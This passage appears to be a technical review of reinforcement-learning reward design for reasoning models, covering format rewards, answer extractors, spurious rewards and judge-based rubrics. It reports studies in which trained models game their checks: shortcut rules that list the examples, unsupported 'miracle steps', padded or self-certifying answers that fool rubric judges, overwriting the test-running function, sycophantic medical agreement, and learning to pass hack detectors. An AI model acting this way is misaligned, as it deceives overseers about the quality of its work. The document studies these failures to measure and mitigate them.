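The 3.6-point drop in greedy accuracy is weak evidence of harm, because it amounts to 11 questions out of 300 and evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The 15-point gap between the format-only and correctness runs is harder to explain by chance, since all three correctness runs scored between 78.3% and 79.3%. The format-only run also processed fewer than half as many tokens over the same number of responses, probably because it taught the model to finish sooner while the correctness reward encouraged longer reasoning.

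On GSM8K, though, training with only the format reward did as well as training with the correctness reward. Without the format-only run as a control, a reader would credit the whole gain on that benchmark to the correctness reward.

### When format-only training destroys accuracy

Results were much worse in a smaller 2026 experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 GSM8K questions and rewarded it only for putting its answer in answer tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Unreadable answers cannot explain the fall, because the accuracy score uses the last number in the response, with or without tags. One guess is that the model stopped working through the problems because any number between the tags earned the full reward.

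Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop came in the first 20 steps, by which time format compliance was 0.968 and accuracy 0.060. After that, nearly every response earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from, and nothing in the reward could bring accuracy back. In a companion run that weighted correctness at 0.7 and format at 0.3, both accuracy and format compliance rose. Each version ran once, with 50 test questions, so small differences between runs mean little, but the drop in accuracy in the first run is large.

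Chaudhry's model had less to change because it already gave an explicit answer in 77% of its samples, usually after reasoning, whereas the smaller model used the tags less than half the time. A format reward may do less harm when the model already follows the format and reasons through the problem.

### A reward that never asks for an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) produced the reverse failure with Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions. Their reward counted case citations, legal jargon and words. It had no term for correctness or for format, even though the prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

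Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% after training, mostly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had a readable answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. That sample is too small to show that the model kept its legal ability. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy among readable answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the model gave only five readable answers after training.

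Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to their reward. The proof assumes that adding an answer leaves the other features unchanged, in which case answering at the end of an equally long response is also optimal. The token limit put answering at a disadvantage. Responses could run to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, more than the limit allows. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which cut off any answer due at the end. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer. Running the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations.

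They suggest deducting at least 0.5 when a response has no readable answer. By their figures, each word adds about 0.0045 to the reward, so leaving room for a ten-word answer would lower the reward by about 0.045. A penalty of 0.5 is much larger than that, but it would not close the gap between a bare "Answer: Yes" and a long essay, which scores about 2 points more. It also would not make the answers more accurate.

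### Splitting accuracy into two factors

The legal result is an instance of an identity that Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write out for any fixed extractor:

$$\text{accuracy}=\underbrace{q}_{\text{share of readable answers}}\times\underbrace{u}_{\text{accuracy among readable answers}}$$

For the legal model, the product is 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after.

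*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) gives the figures needed to do the same for a format-only run. It reports two runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems, one with a correctness reward and one with a reward for any answer the program could parse. The table shows the results on MATH-500. The last column divides accuracy by the boxed share, assuming that an answer outside a box never counts.

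| Reward | Answers in a box | Accuracy | Accuracy among boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Format only | 94% | 65.0% | 69.1% |
| Correctness | 100% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

If format-only training had raised the boxed share to 94% and left accuracy among boxed answers at 60%, the score would have been 56.4%. Boxing more answers therefore accounts for 20.4 of the 29 points gained, and higher accuracy among boxed answers accounts for the other 8.6. The split depends on which change is counted first, because the score is the product of the two factors. Counting accuracy first gives 23.5 points for boxing and 5.5 for accuracy. In both cases, boxing more answers accounts for at least 70% of the gain.

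The correctness reward produced more boxed answers than the format reward did. Only answers that the grading program could parse received the correctness reward, so the model learned the format without a separate format reward, as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

Before training, hardly any of the responses without a box contained a correct answer. The paper checked this with a second model, QwQ-32B, which judged whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. It judged that 35.8% did, almost the same as the program's figure of 36.0%. Most of the responses without a box had therefore presumably failed to reach a correct answer, and the readability gain in this case reflected a real improvement in what the model wrote.

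Chang and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a correctness reward that read only the number after four hash signs. Under that strict extractor, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under a lenient one that falls back on the last number in the response, it rose by only 4.6 points, so nearly 60 points of the apparent gain came from correct answers that the strict extractor had been missing. Rewording the prompt alone raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

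Both experiments show a large rise in $q$, and they cannot be distinguished using the identity alone. The same responses have to be read again to determine whether they contained the missing answers.

### Why format rewards helped Qwen so much

The best-known format-only runs are in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and rewarded any response that contained a non-empty `\boxed{}`. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points from 49.4%, compared with gains of 29.1 points from a correctness reward and 21.4 from a random reward. Since the random reward raised accuracy more than the format reward did, something other than boxing must have contributed to the gains.

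Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python, although it could not run the code, and these responses were correct more often than the others. At step 150 of the format-only run, 93% of its responses contained Python, and it answered 110 more of the 500 questions correctly than before training. About 83 of those 110 came from questions on which it had switched from prose to code. By step 300 it had apparently lost some of this gain.

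A later run gave the format reward only to responses without the word "python". The model still had to box its answer, but its accuracy no longer improved. Readable answers alone therefore contributed little in this model, and the format reward worked mainly by reinforcing the useful habit of writing Python code, which happened to occur alongside boxed answers.

The same reward can strengthen a bad habit. An OLMo2 model fine-tuned on examples wrote code in 98% of its responses, although it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Format-only training made the problem worse, but the model's accuracy rose by 8.9 points when the reward also required responses to contain no Python. The accuracy of the other OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed level or fell under rewards that ignored correctness.

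Later results for models other than Qwen are more mixed. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter format check that also tests whether the answer is a valid mathematical expression. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format-only reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

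| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B, based on Mistral | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

So format-only training can help other model families. All four of these models had extra training in mathematics and the general-purpose Llama and OLMo models did not, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek-Math also started so close to zero that it probably gave few readable answers at first. For the Qwen model, the format-only and correctness runs improved at a similar rate for about 15 steps, and then the format-only run levelled off, as expected once most responses pass the format check.

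Random rewards are harder to explain, because they favour no behaviour. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* lists two rival explanations. Stronger models may suffer less when wrong answers are rewarded by chance, or the model may have seen the test questions in pretraining, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the contamination argument to format-only rewards and predicts that they will bring out memorised answers.

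A format reward probably works without clipping, because it favours particular responses. Xin and colleagues turned clipping off in a run that rewarded format and length, and average accuracy still rose from 36.6% to 55.0%. Chaudhry's recipe makes only one update per batch, so clipping has little effect, and its random-reward run lost almost 20 points.

That loss may be partly due to chance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards, using responses written by an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80.0%, so a single run of the control could have been misleading. They also found that checkpoints from ordinary pretraining gained little from random rewards, while some runs gained a great deal once the model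 had begun training on a more selective mix of data.

### Which extractors and controls to report

The choice of extractor can matter more than the training. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took models that other teams had already trained with RLVR on mathematics and compared their answers with those of the base models on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. On 500 science questions, Lyu's own extractor and several copied from public code gave very different gains for the same pair of models:

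| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 points |
| In the box or in an answer stated in the text (Lyu's own extractor) | +9.8 points |
| In the box, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 point |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The base model tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the trained model boxed the letter. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all trained with *SimpleRL-Zoo* or a related recipe, 82% of the gain measured by the public extractors disappeared when Lyu read both models' answers by the same rules. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain disappeared. Lyu generated the responses with new prompts, so these percentages do not apply to the original teams' published gains.

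Lyu recommends naming the extractor used for each score, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and rescoring the same responses with a second extractor. None of this requires more training. The extraction rate after training is just as important, because without it the legal model would appear to have lost legal knowledge. The share of responses cut off at the token limit should be reported with it.

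The second extractor also needs checking. Chaudhry's first version rejected answers in bold type and marked 3,326 correct responses as wrong. The study used those scores to sort questions by difficulty, so almost a quarter of the questions it labelled hard were ones the model had answered correctly in a format the extractor rejected. A lenient extractor can instead credit a number that the model never gave as its answer, so people should also read a sample of the responses.

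A study of a composite reward needs at least three comparison runs, one that rewards only correctness, one that rewards only format and one that gives random rewards, all using the same questions and prompt. Each run should be repeated with several seeds, given the spread that Mao and colleagues found. The study should report both greedy and sampled accuracy, because Chaudhry's format-only run looks harmful on one and helpful on the other. Using at least one model from outside the Qwen family and one test written after the models' pretraining would guard against the habits and memorised answers that may have inflated the early results.

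The control that takes the least compute is to give the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat this baseline. On MATH-500, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* found that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on that same example with a correctness reward raised it to 79.2%. The gain from training is thus 28 points over the original model and about 4 over the prompted one.

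## Whether the reasoning that passes the check is real

A gain in accuracy that remains under these controls doesn't show that the model derived its answers, because neither a format check nor an answer checker tests whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

### Rules that only list the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and must write a general rule for which trains go east. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car, but the model can take a shortcut and write only that train 0 goes east. A checker that compares the predicted directions with the given ones accepts both answers.

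To tell general rules from statements about particular trains, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and leave everything else unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 no longer matches anything. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, both trained with RLVR, regularly produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. The models produced 40 shortcuts in total on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share of shortcuts reached 74% on hard tasks for one model. Some outputs listed the eastbound trains openly. Others hid the list in a statement phrased as a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has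 car 0_1, or car 1_1", and so on. A check on form would also accept these statements.

These models differ in more than RLVR, so the comparison alone can't identify the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of the same base model and changing only the checker. With the label checker, the reward on the original puzzles rose above the reward on the renamed ones partway through training. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

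Renaming takes little compute and tests substance, but it works only because the answer is a rule that a program can apply to new trains. A program cannot rerun a derivation written in prose this way.

### Right answers from searching and guessing

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* examines derivations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counts a solution as hacked if the answer is right but a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number, replaces the step the problem is meant to test. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, which the researchers used to develop and test a panel of three language model judges. The panel then assessed 3,528 solutions from eleven models.

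It flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The table shows results for five of the models on the two harder groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
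| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but it falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini once the flagged answers are removed. Gemini's low flag rate may be partly due to the panel's voting rule. Gemini is one of the three judges and does not assess its own solutions, so both other judges had to agree to flag one. For models outside the panel, any two of the three judges were enough.

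The panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions, so the paper describes its rates as lower bounds. But with those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks, so the rates for the better models could be too high. The false-alarm rate must also vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged so few of the easy solutions.

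The definition is also open to dispute. In one problem, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until six primes gave the right product. The paper calls this a hack because a search replaced the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct. Some flagged solutions may therefore be sound mathematics by an unintended method.

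The researchers also told three models to derive the answer rigorously or say that they could not. As the instruction became stricter, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Under the strictest version, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. Accuracy excluding hacked answers fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The experiment changed only the prompt, but it suggests that training with an effective reasoning penalty could lower measured accuracy on hard questions by removing lucky answers, while reducing real ability less.

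### Marking the derivation with a rubric

A correctness reward can teach these habits. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Four annotators sorted the model's solutions that had right answers but unsound reasoning into six types. In a numerical coincidence, for example, the model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In a miracle step, the model suddenly states the right result after reasoning that does not lead to it.

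Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that easy or guessable problems could also contribute.

Their remedy replaces the correctness reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a rubric, or marking scheme, for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six faults. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to apply the rubric and give a score from 0 to 10. On AIME 2024, they measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeded:

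| Reward | Right answer | Right answer with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Gemini graded the validity of the reasoning and also supplied the rubrics and scores used to train the reward model. A single wrong approval in 1,024 attempts counts as a success, so the last column is sensitive to Gemini's errors. However, its grades agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90) and showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The gain in correct answers is the firmer result because it does not depend on Gemini's grades.

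Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that happened not to affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more chances for small mistakes. No run had Gemini score solutions directly, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's knowledge of the problems.

The scoring model's F1 for finding unsound solutions was 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model that received only a list of the faults and 0.381 for a process reward model. But 17.6% of the solutions to which the scoring model gave full marks were unsound.

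### Multiplying the reasoning score by the answer score

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, keep the correctness reward and multiply it by scores for the reasoning. Their models answer questions about images, and each response begins with a decision on whether the question needs reasoning. The reward is:

$$R=0.9\,\bigl(R_{\text{judge}}\times R_{\text{think}}\times R_{\text{answer}}\bigr)+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

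$R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the decision matches a label for the question's difficulty and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{think}}$ averages three pass/fail scores from a judge model, which checks whether the logic is coherent, the facts are accurate and the answer follows from the reasoning. A model that guesses correctly on a hard question without reasoning therefore receives only the format credit of 0.1.

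Shu and colleagues say that empty or irrelevant reasoning also reduces the product to zero. Their definitions do not guarantee this, because the score for facts is 1 unless the judge finds a contradiction. Filler that makes no false claims could keep a third of $R_{\text{think}}$, so a correct guess after it would earn 0.4, compared with 0.1 for a wrong answer.

The ablations compare ways of combining the scores in an 8-billion-parameter model. MathVision and LogicVista test reasoning about images.

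| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Average of judgement, thinking and answer | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product of judgement, thinking and answer | 49.4% | 63.8% |

Averaging the reasoning scores into the reward did slightly worse than ignoring them, while multiplying them in did better. Averaging rewards plausible reasoning even when it ends in a wrong answer, which multiplying does not do. Length rewards also worked better when only right answers could earn them. The differences are small, and Shu and colleagues give one score per version, so the drop from averaging could be chance.

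The gain from the reasoning reward is also small compared with the gain from the earlier fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 400,000 worked examples raised the model's average across six reasoning benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 59.3%. The reasoning reward added between 1.6 and 3.2 points on the four benchmarks for which Shu and colleagues report its effect.

$R_{\text{judge}}$ differs from an ordinary reasoning penalty because it also discourages reasoning on questions that don't need it. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the model scored 90.5% when it never reasoned and 88.7% when it always did. With the full reward, it reasoned on 7.5% of the questions and scored 91.3%. On MathVision, accuracy was 27.6% without reasoning and 48.7% with it. Penalizing every answer without reasoning would push the model towards the worse choice on OCRBench.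 Avoiding that requires difficulty labels for the training questions, which a simple length or tag check does not need.

### Rubric scores that rise without better answers

In mathematics, an answer key can confirm that a rubric reward has helped, but open-ended questions have no such key, and the results there are less encouraging. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

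The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three more capable models, which played no part in training, as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and measured how many all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
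|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column understates the problem with the weak judge because it averages over all criteria on responses written before training, whereas the second covers only what the model has just learned in training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

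Both judges made similar mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The judges credited a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Strong models that used the rubric rated the trained model's responses higher, but strong models that judged overall quality without it rated the responses from before training higher. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Every criterion in these datasets rewarded including something, so the rubrics did not penalize errors or padding. Mang and colleagues' rubrics target specific faults, which may be one reason for their better results.

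A judge can also give credit for content that a response only claims to contain. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One response to a request for a physics derivation stated that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to another response with the formulas written out.

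This happened in a model first fine-tuned on examples from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for such claims. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it to give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average.

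Before reinforcement learning, a second model learned by writing its own responses and matching the larger model's predictions for each next token. The search flagged 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The fine-tuning examples may therefore have introduced the claims, which the judge then rewarded. In another run, the examples came from a larger model that had not been told to maximise the score, and the fine-tuned model produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

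### Penalising detected hacks

Developers can also look for hacks and penalise them instead of scoring good reasoning. The Microsoft team tried this without success in *Med-RLVR*. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, tests the approach with Qwen3-4B in two environments. In a programming task, the model can replace the function that runs the tests. In a medical conversation, it earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion.

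The researchers compared penalising detected hacks, removing them from the update, and inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model during training that the hack is acceptable and dropping that instruction afterwards. Models trained with the best interventions did about as well on the tasks as models trained without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of the project, reports that without an intervention, the model in the programming task found the loophole within about 100 steps and went on to hack 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests kept hacking near 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Removing the detected hacks left a hacking rate of 0.9%. Inoculation prompting gave partial protection that varied widely between runs,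 and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

Realistic detectors gave mixed results. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, kept the hacking rate at 0%. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge also gave some protection, but the model being trained learned less about programming because the judge flagged many legitimate solutions. Each version had only three runs.

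*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a follow-up with ten runs per version, found that most runs with simple detector penalties still ended in hacking, because a model can learn to pass a detector's check without stopping the hacking.

The follow-up also gives the figures needed to work out how accurate a detector must be if its errors are random. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag deducts 3. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty earns more. In general, for a detector with accuracy $a$ and a model that solves a fraction $q$ of the problems, honest attempts earn more when:

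$$a>1-\frac{q}{2}$$

The detector must be right more than 82.5% of the time at a solve rate of 35%, and more than 95% of the time at a solve rate of 10%. Harder questions therefore need a more accurate detector, but the panel in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* also found the most shortcuts on those questions.

The medical environment has a similar threshold. An answer scores 1 if it matches the physician's and 0.5 if it matches a patient's wrong suggestion. Half of the patients suggest the right answer, so a model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.75. A model that diagnoses independently scores higher only if it is right more than about three quarters of the time.

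### Judges and cheap rules

A rule that takes little compute is often better than a language model judge at checking the final answer alone. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. Both rates were higher than those of the rule-based checker that rejected the decimal answer to the island problem. Unlike rules, judges tend to accept wrong answers.

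Errors that the check accepts are more dangerous when the model can learn to produce them. Flipping the rewards on 40% of the training questions lowered one model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, because the errors followed no pattern that the model could exploit. One judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it were just the words "Thought Process:".

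Judges also cost more than regular expressions, which are almost free. A run of 200 steps with 256 responses per step requires 51,200 judgements. Wong reports spending $884 on calls to the Haiku judge and about $7,000 on GPU rental for the whole project, although only some of the runs used the judge. Mang and colleagues kept costs down by having Gemini write one rubric per problem and a small model apply it. Having Gemini score every step of every solution directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem.

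A cheaper judge can be good enough for some tasks. In *SAIL-RL*, replacing Gemini-2.5-Pro with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge lowered the MathVision score from 49.4% to 48.4%. The rubric experiments with GPT-4o-mini suggest that this may not hold for other tasks.

Combining the two kinds of check reduces both judge calls and errors. Under a product reward, reasoning earns nothing when the answer is wrong, so a program can check the answer first and call the judge only for right answers. If the model solves a quarter of the questions, this saves three quarters of the calls. However, the judge never sees a correct answer that the program cannot read. In the final evaluation for *OPD Before RL*, the judge had to quote the text that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the response. This makes it harder for a response to earn credit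 for content it lacks, though the quoted passage may still be wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the model write responses given the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same responses without it. In their runs with the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of when the reference panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which responses are unsound.

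A reward based only on the written response cannot establish that the model used the reasoning it wrote, even if the text is judged perfectly. A model that recalls an answer can write a valid derivation of it, and the text may be identical to what it would have written if it had worked the answer out. This may not matter to someone who only wants a solution they can check, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer.
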